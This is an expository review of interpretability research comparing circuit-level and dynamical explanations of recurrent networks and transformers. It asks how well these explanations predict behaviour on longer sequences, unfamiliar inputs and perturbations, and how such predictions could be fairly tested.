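Many tasks don't require a network to hold a continuous value, so a network that solves one may not contain a ring. In *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, Turner, Dabholkar and Barak started with about the simplest such task. A network of two neurons starts in the state (1, 0) and must be at (0, 1) ten time units later. Its four weights are free, and the task doesn't constrain what the network does afterwards.

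They trained 10,000 of these networks from random initial weights and describe three kinds of solution. In the first, the state approaches a stable fixed point near the target and stays there. In the second, it joins a limit cycle, a closed loop that it repeats, which passes near the target. In the third, it passes through the target and then gradually decays to zero. All three kinds give the right answer at time 10, but their outputs differ afterwards. Some solutions form a continuous family of weights and others lie in separate regions of weight space, so the initial weights largely determine which kind a network reaches.

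The main experiments used 400 plain recurrent networks of 20 to 50 units for each of three tasks. In the first task, the network receives a "ready" pulse and then a "set" pulse 20 to 50 steps later, and has to reproduce the interval by producing a "go" pulse the same number of steps after the "set" pulse. The other two tasks are to compare the strengths of two pulses separated by a delay, and to compare the lengths of two intervals.

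Turner and colleagues reduced each network's dynamics to a small graph. The procedure is roughly as follows:

1. Run the network without input until it slows down or enters a cycle, and record the path as a chain of states.
2. Inject the task's pulses at the points where the task allows them, and follow the new path from each.
3. Merge two paths when the distance between them is small compared with the speed at which the state is moving.
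4. Simplify the result with local rules until only differences in output, past and future remain.

Each arrow in the finished graph represents either a pulse or the network's own motion. A limit cycle appears as a node with an arrow back to itself. The graph shows the order in which stages can occur, but not how long each one lasts.

Two of the networks for the interval task show how this accounts for behaviour on longer intervals. Both perform well on intervals of 20 to 50 steps. In one, the "ready" pulse starts a countdown from the longest training interval, and the "set" pulse moves the state back to an earlier point on the same path. If the countdown finishes before the "set" pulse arrives, the network produces its "go" pulse too early. In the other, the path after the "ready" pulse bends into an almost complete circle, and on longer intervals it leads into a limit cycle. The network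 then can't distinguish an interval from one that is a full lap longer, because the state is the same after both.

The link also appeared in the comparison of pulse strengths. Some networks stored the first pulse as a slow point and others as a limit cycle. The cycling did not affect the output during training, but with longer delays and stronger pulses the output began to oscillate. Turner and colleagues found the relation between the paths and the later behaviour less clear in the comparison of intervals.

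The four most common graphs accounted for 93 percent of the networks on interval reproduction and 88 percent on interval comparison, and the eight most common accounted for 69 percent on pulse comparison. This is a real simplification of 1,200 different sets of weights. But Turner and colleagues made the graphs by running the networks for very long times, so a graph that matches the late behaviour is partly a record of that behaviour.

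Turner and colleagues therefore also tried to predict each network's graph from its activity on training-length trials. They measured features such as the curvature of the path and the speed at its end, trained a classifier on 90 percent of the networks and tested it on the rest, and repeated this 50 times. They scored the predictions with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The scores were 0.46 for pulse comparison, 0.45 for interval comparison, and 0.61 for interval reproduction in a separate set of GRUs. If chance agreement were 20 percent, a kappa of 0.46 would mean the classifier was right 57 percent of the time. Training-length activity therefore helps predict what happens later, but predictions from these features were often wrong. On interval reproduction in plain networks, the classifier mostly confused two types that behave similarly until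 after the "go" pulse, and it had the least evidence about what happens after that pulse.

How much the networks vary also depends on the task. When Turner and colleagues trained networks to add up one of two signals, all the networks formed an approximate line attractor, and their responses to new tests differed only in degree. The researchers suggest that networks have less freedom when a task requires an informative output at every step than when it requires an answer only at the end.

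### Maze solvers that never settle

Researchers have used a simpler dynamical idea to explain why some networks can solve larger problems than those they were trained on. The network applies the same block of computation repeatedly and supposedly gets closer to the solution each time until it reaches a fixed point, so a harder problem only needs more steps.

In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues checked this idea on two published maze solvers trained on 9 × 9 mazes. DT-Net is an ordinary recurrent network, and PI-Net is an implicit network, which means its output is by definition read from a fixed point. They gave each network 100 mazes of every size up to 99 × 99. With 3,000 steps, DT-Net solved all of them. PI-Net solved nearly all the smaller mazes but did worse on those larger than 59 × 59, and running it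 for 3,000 steps instead of 1,000 made no difference.

They then examined the hidden states between steps 3,001 and 3,400, using a method that counts the clusters and loops the states form. PI-Net had reached a fixed point on every maze. DT-Net had done so on only 15 of 100 mazes of the training size, and on none of the larger ones up to 59 × 59. It alternated between two states on most mazes (79 to 100 out of 100, depending on size) and between two loops on a few.

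Settling was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for solving a maze. DT-Net solved the larger mazes without settling, while PI-Net settled on every 69 × 69 maze but did not solve them all. Knutson and colleagues found no correlation between how a network's hidden state eventually behaved and whether its answer was right.

The readout explains how this is possible. In the two-unit network with output h₁ + h₂, suppose the difference between the units flipped its sign at every step instead of dying out. The hidden state would never settle, but the output would be the same as before. Similarly, many hidden states of a maze solver correspond to the same drawn path, and the state can move among them for ever. One can weaken the explanation to say that the state must end up somewhere among these. That is true, but it says little more than that the network solves the maze. (It does have a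 practical consequence. A program that stops the network once its state has stopped changing would never stop DT-Net on the mazes where it ends up in a cycle.)

The account of the algorithm predicted the network's behaviour better than the account of the end state. The algorithm, dead-end filling, solves a maze by blocking off dead ends until only the route is left. DT-Net's output matched the algorithm's on 98.8 percent of 143,000 mazes of various sizes, including mazes with loops, where both give the same wrong answer. The match was worse when the starting point had several exits, so the network has learned the algorithm only approximately. Still, knowing the algorithm would have let someone correctly predict success on larger mazes of the training kind, which looking only for fixed points would not.

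### Circuits and the length at which a network fails

A circuit explanation can give the exact length at which a network fails if the circuit is simple enough. In the chain of ten units that each copy their predecessor, the wiring shows that an input vanishes after ten steps, which can't be seen from the eigenvalues. This is much harder to do for a trained transformer or a state-space model (a kind of recurrent network with a mostly linear update). A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 in which a circuit account of either predicted the failing length in advance.

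Some studies do connect circuits with performance on longer inputs. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) uses mean ablation to map how much a task relies on each of a transformer's 36 attention heads. It compares the maps of related tasks, such as addition and subtraction with reversed digits, and correlates the difference between them with the gap in how well the tasks generalise. This could help predict whether the ability to handle longer inputs carries over from one task to another, but not the length at which the model fails on either task.

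The most detailed account is *Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026), which studies looped transformers. These apply the same few layers repeatedly, so they are recurrent in depth. The main task gives the network a starting entity and a list of relations to follow in order, such as "mother of", "employer of", "city of". Training inputs had up to 12 tokens, or 11 relations.

In MR-Loop, one of the two designs by Liang and colleagues, the answer position holds the current entity. At each pass, the network attends to the next relation in the list and applies it to that entity. Liang and colleagues tested this by replacing the entity's activity at the answer position with activity from another input. The network then applied the next relation in the original list to the new entity, even for relations beyond the training length.

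They also found a direction in the activity that marks whether a relation has been used yet. On inputs of length 20, replacing the 14th relation's activity with that of a used one cut accuracy on that step to 9.4 percent. Adding the direction back restored accuracy to its normal level of 93.8 percent, while adding a random direction of the same size had no effect. This is good evidence that the network reuses one mechanism at lengths it was never trained on, so the circuit account explains why the network generalises at all.

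On inputs of length 30, the network got only 5.5 percent of steps right between the 12th and 19th relations. Liang and colleagues replaced the activity in the answer position with the activity from the same pass when the network ran on only the first 20 tokens of the input. Accuracy on those steps rose to 83.6 percent, although the relations were left unchanged. Most of the damage on these steps was therefore in the answer position, which holds the entity.

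No one could have predicted from this that length 30 was too long. The strength of the marker for waiting relations stayed near 28 up to the 15th relation, then fell to 16.1 at the 21st and 9.1 at the 23rd. Extrapolating from the training lengths would have predicted no weakening.

Liang and colleagues do give a formula that could in principle produce a forecast. If hₖ is the chance of a first error at step k, given that all earlier steps were correct, the chance of getting through K steps without an error is

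(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_K).

With a constant error rate of 1 percent, this is 90 percent after 11 steps and 75 percent after 29. But the error rate isn't constant, and it depends on more than the step. The steps the network got wrong on inputs of length 30 were ones it could do when the input stopped at 20. Applying the formula with the error rate from shorter inputs would therefore have greatly overestimated the network's accuracy on longer ones. Liang and colleagues offer the formula only as a qualitative explanation of why errors build up when the network rarely recovers from them.

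The second design, DR-Loop, stores each intermediate entity at the position of its own relation. After some extra passes, a probe could still read the right entity from the activity in 96.9 percent of cases, but the network's score for the next step had dropped from 0.650 to 0.038. The stored content was therefore a poor guide to whether the network could still use it. An explanation that listed only what each position stores would have missed this. It would also need to describe how the stored activity changes from one pass to the next, which is a dynamical property, even though the rest of the account is about positions and attention.

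Some success on longer inputs has little to do with either kind of explanation. In another task from Liang and colleagues, the network starts with a number. At each step it multiplies the number by a given multiplier, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed modulus. If the modulus is 50 and two successive multipliers are 10 and 5, the result is 6 whatever the number was before, so the network can ignore everything earlier. With a prime modulus and non-zero multipliers, no step loses information. MR-Loop generalised to longer inputs for all five composite moduli tested, but for only one of three primes. With a modulus of 50, a probe recovered the earlier intermediate numbers only weakly, and the calculation became clear mainly near the end. A network can therefore get long sequences right without doing the whole computation, and someone who knew only the task could have guessed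 which moduli would be easier.

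## Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

Two explanations that agree on every familiar input can disagree on inputs that differ in kind rather than length. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the example of an English-to-Spanish translation model with a neuron that makes it choose the masculine article. If every doctor in the training text is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron may detect doctors or it may detect men. Both explanations fit all the training sentences, but testing the model on a sentence about a female doctor would distinguish them.

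### Counting or nesting

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers on a task designed to have this kind of ambiguity. The networks classified strings of up to 40 parentheses as valid or invalid, much like Redwood Research's parenthesis checker. Half of the training strings were properly nested, and the other half had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. A network could therefore get every training string right either by counting and ignoring the order, or by learning the nesting rule, which also checks the running count. The test strings had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in an invalid order, such as "))((", so a network that only counted would accept them all, while one that had learned the nesting rule would reject them all.

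The networks had one to three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and one of three strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Li and colleagues trained 15 networks for each combination, varying the random starting weights and the order of the data. All 270 classified at least 99 percent of familiar strings correctly, but they differed widely on the test strings. Sixty-six accepted every test string, as counting requires, and 61 of these had one layer. Twenty-eight rejected at least 90 percent, and all of these had two or three layers.

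Another 18 networks, all with one layer and no weight decay, classified the test strings by their first symbol alone. They can't have relied on this rule for familiar strings, because it misclassifies half of the invalid ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training and that the networks learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. If so, a mechanism with no visible effect on familiar inputs determines the networks' answers on unfamiliar ones.

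To predict which rule a network would follow, Li and colleagues measured how strongly each head attended from the end-of-string marker, where the network gives its answer, to each position in familiar strings. A position violates the nesting rule if more parentheses have closed than opened by that point. In "())(()", only the third position is a violation. A head tracks violations in a string if every violation gets more attention than every other position, or if every violation gets less. Li and colleagues predicted that a network would follow the nesting rule if it had a head that tracked violations in at least 80 percent of the relevant strings.

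Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 percent of those with such a head rejected most of the test strings. The prediction missed about a third of the networks that rejected most of the strings, perhaps because a transformer can also check nesting with almost uniform attention.

Li and colleagues also compared this head rule with two other predictors on networks not used in the fitting. Each score is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen non-nesting one, so guessing would score about 0.5.

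| Predictor | Random held-out networks | Networks from an unseen training setting |
|---|---|---|
| Has a violation-tracking head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When similar networks were available for comparison, how a network was trained predicted its behaviour better than its internals did. The internal evidence did better only when Li and colleagues held out a whole combination of depth and weight decay. Even then, the head rule was no better than general statistics unrelated to nesting, such as the largest attention weight. The head rule's advantage is that a person can understand it and apply it without first fitting it to networks whose behaviour on test strings is known.

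Li and colleagues repeated the prediction on a language task, using 79 larger transformers that turn statements such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into questions such as "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A network can learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the one in the main clause, and only sentences like "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" distinguish the two rules. Fifty-nine networks had a head that attended to the main-clause auxiliary on familiar sentences, and 76 percent of these mostly moved that auxiliary on new ones. The published figures imply that, of all 79 networks, 53 did so. Predicting each network's rule from the head is therefore right for 57 networks, compared with 53 for always guessing the main-clause rule.

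### Heads that work against the rule they predict

Li and colleagues then tested whether the attention patterns cause the behaviour they predict. They forced every head in the parenthesis networks to attend equally to all earlier positions. This reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percent. The effects on test strings were much larger, and their direction depended on the type of head.

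Violation-detecting heads always attend more to violations. Sign-matching heads attend to violations if the string ends on one and to the other positions if it doesn't. Every test string ends with equal counts, which is not a violation, so sign-matching heads attend to the non-violations. Both types predicted about equally well that a network followed the nesting rule. But when Li and colleagues made the attention uniform, networks with violation-detecting heads followed the rule less, while networks with sign-matching heads followed it more. Removing the sign-matching pattern therefore strengthened the behaviour it had predicted. The same thing happened when they used average attention instead, and happened more weakly when they made one head uniform at a time.

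This reversal appears when one classifies the heads by their behaviour on the test strings. When heads were classified on familiar strings, as in the original prediction, flattening tended to weaken nesting for both types, perhaps partly because a quarter of the heads that match signs on familiar strings attend to violations on test strings instead. The heads used for the forecast therefore mostly supported the rule, and one needs the new strings to identify the heads that suppress it. In the question task, ablating the predictive heads changed accuracy on new sentences by less than one percentage point. Li and colleagues describe the reversal as proof that such cases exist, not as a general result.

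The effects of ablation on familiar and new strings had a correlation of only 0.24, which is a more serious problem for ablation tests. Li and colleagues suggest that backup components make up for the damage on familiar strings but are unreliable on new ones. Whatever the reason, a network that still works on familiar inputs after an ablation may need the ablated component on other inputs, so loss recovered on the training distribution is a poor guide to which components matter outside it.

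### From a population to a single network

Li and colleagues defend their approach with an instrumentalist view of science, which holds that a theory's purpose is to predict observations and that its concepts needn't correspond to real causes. They point out that geneticists have used correlations to link red hair to painkiller tolerance, and that editing a single gene can disturb unrelated processes. Similarly, an attention pattern may be a trace left by an algorithm without being part of it. Such a pattern resembles a barometer, which doesn't explain storms, but instrumentalists can accept the comparison because a barometer is useful for forecasting them.

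One reply is that a correlation across a population of networks may not hold for a single network. Suppose half of the 180 deeper networks followed the nesting rule. The reported figures would then mean that about 3 percent of the others also had a violation-tracking head. In a population where only 5 percent of networks follow the rule, but the heads are as common within each group as before, only 56 percent of networks with such a head would follow the rule. A forecast based on the head would then be little better than a coin toss.

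This objection limits the instrumentalist argument but does not refute it. A forecast from a population is reasonable for another network trained in the same way, and the scores of 0.85 and 0.73 show roughly how much worse the forecast gets when the training setting changes. But nobody trains hundreds of copies of a large language model to find out which internal signs go with which behaviour. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and add that they knew the candidate rules beforehand. Researchers can test a causal explanation on the one network they have, but given the correlation of 0.24, they should test it on the new kind of input.

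### Causal features in a language model

Causal features did better in a study of a single large model. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer a given prompt correctly. For each task, they started from a mechanism proposed in earlier research. For example, when the model is asked which country a city is in, it should represent the country internally before it produces the answer. They then used an optimiser to search for directions in the model's activity that act as the proposed variable, in this case the country, in interchange interventions.

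Their main method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the answer to a new prompt really came through that variable. Suppose the prompt asks for the country of Kyoto:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record its answer.
2. Copy the activity in the directions that represent the country.
3. Paste it into runs on other cities, using prompts that the model is known to answer correctly.
4. Measure how strongly the model now gives the answer from step 1.

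If the answer carries over reliably, the method predicts that it was correct. If not, the model probably reached it in some other way, and the method predicts an error. Using the method doesn't require knowing which country Kyoto is in. However, it can't detect an error when the model represents the wrong country and then reports it consistently.

The second method, value probing, avoids the extra runs. Huang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to use the same directions to identify which country the model is representing, and took the classifier's highest probability as the score. If the activity lies between the regions for two countries, the probability is low and the method predicts an error.

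They compared these methods with the model's confidence, measured by the probabilities of its output words, and with an ordinary probe, a linear classifier trained to separate right answers from wrong ones using the activity at the end of the prompt. The table covers one changed version of each of the five tasks. Each score is the probability that a method ranks a right answer above a wrong one, first on familiar prompts and then on changed ones. Where a method had several versions, the table gives the best score in each setting.

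| Task | Change to the prompt | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a price is within a range | Different currency symbol | 0.80 → 0.63 | 0.96 → 0.63 | 0.91 → 0.86 | 0.89 → 0.78 |
| Pick the name that isn't repeated | Chinese names | 0.94 → 0.77 | 0.82 → 0.61 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.80 → 0.61 |
| Name a city's country | Example cities all from Suriname | 0.84 → 0.74 | 0.90 → 0.86 | 0.92 → 0.93 | 0.60 → 0.65 |
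| Answer multiple-choice exam questions | Extra option stating that A is correct | 0.81 → 0.77 | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.79 → 0.81 | 0.80 → 0.77 |
| Obey an instruction to withhold knowledge of Harry Potter | Reworded question | 0.68 → 0.74 | 0.94 → 0.65 | 0.92 → 0.77 | 0.77 → 0.65 |

The ordinary probe was the best of these methods for prices and Harry Potter on familiar prompts, but it was not much better than guessing on changed prompts. Counterfactual simulation had the best score in eight of the ten changed settings that Huang and colleagues tested. It also stayed accurate as the change became more severe. The model got 89 percent of countries right when the example cities were from Vietnam and 72 percent when they were from Suriname. One version of the confidence score fell from 0.93 to 0.74 between these settings, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

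The advantage was small on the exam questions. These cover subjects from abstract algebra to international law, and the only mechanism known to apply to all of them concerns the multiple-choice format. Value probing was much less reliable than simulation, so using a causal variable doesn't guarantee a good prediction.

Counterfactual simulation and an ordinary probe differ in more than the features they use, so comparing them doesn't isolate the value of causal features. A cleaner comparison trains the same kind of probe in two places, at the end of the prompt and on the causal variable. In the price, name and city tasks, where these places differ, training on the causal variable raised the probe's score in all six changed settings, by between 0.02 and 0.22. This is good evidence that causal features remain more predictive when the inputs change than features that merely correlate with correct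 answers.

But Huang and colleagues also found features in early layers that had strong causal effects yet predicted errors poorly. They suggest that the model computes these features easily whether or not it then answers correctly. A feature can therefore have a strong effect in a network without helping to predict when the network will fail, just as a sign-matching head can indicate a rule even though the head's own effect opposes that rule.

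The two studies predict different things, so they don't contradict each other. Li and colleagues used activity on familiar strings to predict which rule a network would follow on strings it hadn't seen. Huang and colleagues ran the model on each new prompt and used the resulting activity to judge an answer it had already produced. Their method indicates whether the answer is likely to be wrong, but not what the model will answer instead, and it needs a known mechanism to start from.

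### Simplified models on new data

An explanation that matches a network on familiar inputs can also fail on new ones because it simplifies the network too much. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with two-layer transformers that predict closing brackets. The training strings had 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. The first layer computes the nesting depth at each position, and the second uses the depth to find the last unclosed bracket.

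Friedman and colleagues simplified the activity that determines where the second layer attends by keeping only the few directions in which it varied most. With four directions, the simplified model almost always matched the original's predictions on familiar bracket patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Even with eight directions, the simplified model did poorly at nesting depths of 11 and 12 in cases that the original handled correctly. The main directions seem to capture coarse information, such as whether the depth is odd or even. The finer distinctions that the network needs for unfamiliar patterns account for little of the variation on familiar ones.

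Another simplification erred in the opposite direction, making the network look more accurate than it was. Friedman and colleagues made the second layer attend only to its top-ranked position. The simplified model was faithful on unfamiliar patterns, but on deeper nesting it did slightly better than the original, which got about 75 percent right.

The problem also occurred in models trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplifying individual heads changed more predictions on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The largest effect came from simplifying a head that helps copy earlier words. On repeated words, the simplified model's predictions agreed with the original's 75 percent of the time in Java and as little as 61 percent in the other languages. There was no such gap on more deeply nested Java code, so a match on familiar data sometimes also holds on unfamiliar data.

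Reduced models of a network's dynamics face the same risk, since researchers often build them from the directions with the most variation or fit them to recorded trajectories. For example, a one-unit network might follow the rule h' = 0.98 tanh(h) + x, where tanh flattens out for large values. If familiar inputs keep h between −0.3 and 0.3, the linear rule h' = 0.98 h + x is accurate to within about 3 percent at each step. But if an unusually strong input pushes h to 2 and no input follows, the linear rule predicts 1.96 for the next step, while the network gives 0.94. This error comes from the strength of the input, so it would occur even in a short sequence.

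Pruned circuits can also mislead about how a model will handle new inputs. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tests the name-completing circuit of Wang and colleagues on two new kinds of sentence. According to the published account of the algorithm, the circuit should fail on both. Instead, it kept choosing the right name by a wide margin, while the full model got worse. Someone who ran only the circuit would therefore have overestimated how well the model would do. Reduced models and pruned circuits both leave out parts of the network that may matter little on familiar inputs but a great deal on new ones, so a high score on familiar inputs doesn't establish how well either will do on others.

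### What a fair contest needs

To compare circuit and dynamical explanations fairly, researchers should write down their predictions before they see how the networks respond to the new inputs. Each side would study the same networks on familiar inputs and then predict what every network will do on each new one. Both sides would also have to set their definitions in advance, because later choices can change the result. In the parenthesis study, for example, the conclusion about sign-matching heads depends on whether researchers classify them before or after seeing the heads' responses to the test strings.

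The comparison should also include a baseline that uses only behaviour, such as the networks' output probabilities on familiar inputs. Li and colleagues compared their predictors with one based on training settings, but not with one based on outputs. Without that baseline, one can't tell whether looking inside the networks gives better predictions than their outputs alone.

Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, designed a competition for language models along similar lines. Entrants receive an olympiad mathematics problem, a model that solved it and a type of change to the problem, and must predict whether the model will still succeed after the change. The organisers keep 30 test problems private and run the entries on their own machines. In a trial on sample data, where guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, a probe of the model's internal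 activity was right 58 percent of the time and a classifier based on the model's confidence while reasoning was right 69 percent of the time. Both figures varied by 7 to 10 points between repetitions, so the ranking is uncertain. Entrants may use any signal, including the model's outputs, so a winning entry would show the value of internal evidence only if it beat a good entry that used outputs alone.

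Finally, the contest needs many trained networks, including some from training settings that neither side has studied. If an explanation predicts 70 percent of networks correctly, the standard error is about 8 percentage points with 30 networks and 3 points with 270. The scoring should also reward predicting how networks differ, because an explanation can describe what they share and still miss their differences. For example, the signal-adding networks in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* share a line attractor, but five measures of their dynamics or wiring, including the second-largest eigenvalue, had no significant correlation with their errors on five unusual input patterns.

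The task must allow such differences. Li and colleagues also trained LSTMs on the parenthesis strings, and every one that learned the task rejected more than 60 percent of the test strings. Guessing "nesting" for these networks would nearly always be right, so a contest on them would leave little to predict. The interval and pulse tasks that Turner and colleagues used would be better, because networks trained on them differ more.

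## Predicting the response to perturbation

Tests on longer sequences and unfamiliar inputs leave the network itself intact. An explanation describes what the network's behaviour depends on, so it should also predict what happens when someone perturbs the network.

### Four ways to disturb a network

Researchers can push the hidden state once and let the network run, clamp a component (hold it at a chosen value at every step), change the weights, or change the input, including its noise level. The table shows each perturbation applied to the two-unit network, whose units excite each other through connections of 0.48 and whose sum shrinks by 2 percent per step.

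| Perturbation | Effect | Direct prediction from | What the other account needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to unit 2 once | Output rises by 1, and the extra then fades by 2 percent per step | Dynamical account | A sum over every route from unit 2 to the output |
| Hold unit 2 at 1 | Output settles at 1.96 | Circuit account | The weights into and out of unit 2 |
| Raise the weight from unit 1 to unit 2 by 0.04 | Time constant rises from 50 steps to about 2,500 | Neither alone | Both the location of the weight and the slow direction |
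| Add independent noise with standard deviation 1 to every input | Output varies with a standard deviation of 5 | Dynamical account | A sum over every route and every earlier step |

Predicting the effect of a push also requires a rule for translating the push into the explanation's variables. Here the sum changes by the total change in the two units. A reduced model fitted along a slow manifold, like the polynomial of Marraffa and colleagues, doesn't predict the response to a push off the manifold unless it also describes how the state returns to the manifold.

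For small weight changes there is a formula that combines the two accounts. If the weight from unit j to unit i changes by δ, an eigenvalue changes by about

ℓᵢ rⱼ δ,

where r and ℓ are its right and left eigenvectors, scaled so that the products ℓᵢrᵢ add up to 1. In the two-unit network every ℓᵢrⱼ is one half for the slow mode, so raising a weight by 0.04 should move the eigenvalue from 0.98 to about 1.00. The exact value is 0.9996. In the variant with weights of 0.98, 0.96 and 0.02, which gives the same output on every input sequence, the same change to the same connection has twice the effect. The eigenvalue rises to 1.018, and activity grows without limit. Eigenvalues and outputs alone could not have distinguished the two cases.

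*Disentangling Computation in Multi-Task Neural Networks with the Green's Operator* (2026) compares two linear networks that follow the same trajectory and have the same eigenvalues but differ in one connection, from y to x. Perturbing y has a lasting effect on x in one network and none in the other.

Eigenvalues have the same limitation in trained networks. *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space* (2026) rewrites the recurrent weights in coordinates where modes feed one another in one direction only, so removing a coupling between two modes leaves the eigenvalues of the weight matrix unchanged. The paper removes such couplings from 64-unit networks trained on three tasks: a three-bit memory, sine waves and adding up one of several signals. Removing some couplings made little difference, but which ones varied with the task and the trained solution, and none was safe to remove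 in every network.

### A network that switches at random

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre and colleagues explained one network at both the dynamical and the circuit level, then tested the explanation by intervening on the network. They trained recurrent networks to imitate hidden Markov models. Such a model is always in one of a few hidden states. At each step it may switch states, with fixed probabilities, and it produces an output whose probabilities depend on the state. The simplest of their six models has two states and a 5 percent chance of switching at each step. One state produces output 1 in 99 percent of cases, and the other produces output 3 just as often.

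The networks received only random noise and had to turn it into sequences with the right statistics. Those that Torre and colleagues analysed have 150 units and receive 100 new random numbers at every step. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. The trained networks closely matched the models' output frequencies and their probabilities of moving from one output to another.

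Torre and colleagues found that such a network has a single fixed point, whereas one might expect a stable fixed point for each hidden state, with noise occasionally moving the network from one to another. Without input, the networks settled at the single fixed point from random starting states. With noise, the hidden state of the two-state network travelled around a closed orbit, always in the same direction, and lingered in two slow regions, one for each common output. They divided the orbit into three kinds of region according to how long the most likely output stays the same.

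| Region | Average steps until the most likely output changes | Local motion |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster | More than 8 | Nearly all directions contract |
| Kick-zone | 2 to 8 | A few directions are unstable |
| Transition | Fewer than 2 | The state moves almost deterministically to the next cluster |

To check these descriptions, they restarted the network 30 times from the same state, using identical, partly new or completely new noise. Runs from a transition region stayed close together whatever the noise. Runs from a cluster spread out, and some crossed the kick-zone while others fell back. Noise therefore determines when the network leaves a cluster but has little effect on where it goes next.

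They then looked for the units responsible. Two groups of three units, which they call kick neurons, have strongly negative inputs in the clusters, inputs near zero in the kick-zones and positive inputs in the transitions. Therefore, a little noise can turn them on in a kick-zone. Each group starts the transition in one direction, and its members excite one another and inhibit the other group. Two larger populations, of about 70 units, accumulate the noise. Each population excites itself and one group of kick neurons, and inhibits the other population and the other group.

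To test this circuit, the researchers scaled either the kick neurons' activity or the noise reaching them through the larger populations. The normal and altered networks ran for 60 steps from the same starting states and with the same noise. When the scaling factor was zero, the state stayed trapped in its cluster in both cases. When the factor was two, the state still switched but overshot the opposite cluster, much as it does with stronger noise. Interfering with units outside the larger populations did not stop the switching.

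Silencing removed the Jacobian's critical pairs, which are pairs of complex eigenvalues with magnitude close to 1 that accompany sustained rotation, and doubling left their number unchanged. The same intervention thus had the expected effect on the behaviour, the path of the hidden state and the local dynamics.

Fixed-point analysis missed this mechanism because it describes the network with its input switched off, but this network needs input to keep its state changing. The published update rule also implies that if the network has only one fixed point, the Jacobian is undefined there. The rule has no constant terms, so multiplying all inputs and the starting state by a positive number multiplies every later state by the same number. With the input off, any positive multiple of a nonzero fixed point would also be a fixed point, so a single fixed point must be zero. At zero, every unit is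 exactly at its threshold, where its response has a kink.

Torre and colleagues report that the radius of the orbit grows linearly with the variance of the noise, which they varied from 0.1 to 4. But by this scaling rule, the radius should grow with the standard deviation, doubling rather than quadrupling when the variance rises from 1 to 4. Either the linear relation is only approximate or the trained networks had constant terms that the published equation leaves out.

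The circuit alone would also have been misleading. Its two populations excite themselves and inhibit each other, which is a standard design for a switch with two stable states. The dynamical analysis showed that the network has no such states and that switching depends on noise. The circuit analysis identified six units out of 150 whose silencing stops the switching. A description of the orbit could not have identified them without a link back to the units.

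The combined explanation also makes a prediction about the lengths of stays. In the two-state model, the chance of switching is the same at every step, so 23 percent of stays last five steps or fewer. Torre and colleagues describe the network's switching as quasi-periodic. If the state has to travel part of the way around an orbit before it can switch again, very short stays should be rarer in the network than in the model. Comparing the lengths of stays would reveal this difference, which wouldn't show up in output frequencies or transitions between successive outputs.

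The networks reused the mechanism for models with more states. For chains of three to five states, the networks still had a single orbit with no additional slow regions, and they produced the intermediate output probabilities by changing how the readout lines up with the orbit. For models with three fully connected states or four states in a ring, the networks had several orbits, each joining a pair of clusters.

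### Lesions in a network with fifteen tasks

When one network performs many tasks, a lesion can test whether the tasks share a mechanism. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024) trains networks on 15 tasks, with an input that indicates the current one. In MemoryPro, the network receives a direction, remembers it through a delay and then responds in the same direction. MemoryAnti is the same, except that the network responds in the opposite direction. A response is correct if it falls within 18 degrees of the target.

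Apart from noise, the inputs stay constant within each period of a trial, so each period has its own set of fixed points. Driscoll and colleagues found that tasks with similar requirements share fixed points. For example, MemoryPro and MemoryAnti both store the remembered direction on the same approximate ring of fixed points. During the delay, this ring lies in directions of state space that don't affect the readout, and it rotates into directions that do when the signal to respond arrives. They call a reusable pattern of motion like this a dynamical motif.

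To connect motifs to units, they measured how much each unit's activity varied across stimuli in each period of each task, and grouped units with similar profiles. They then silenced one group at a time for whole trials in a network of 128 units. The table lists their six example lesions.

| Function of the silenced units | Task that uses it | Comparison that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed response | MemoryPro, when responding | MemoryPro, while receiving the stimulus |
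| Reversing the direction | MemoryAnti | MemoryPro |
| Processing the first type of stimulus | Choosing the stronger of two stimuli of the first type | The same task with the second type |
| Processing the second type of stimulus | Choosing the stronger of two stimuli of the second type | The same task with the first type |
| Remembering a category | Comparing the categories of two stimuli | Choosing the stronger of two stimuli |
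| Remembering an exact direction | Choosing the stronger of two stimuli | Comparing the categories of two stimuli |

The lesions mainly harmed the tasks that used the affected motif. For instance, silencing the delayed-response units impaired only tasks with a delayed response. In MemoryPro, the fixed points barely moved while the network received the stimulus, but the ring hardly rotated towards the readout when the network had to respond. This explains the errors better than a list of impaired tasks because it shows which step failed.

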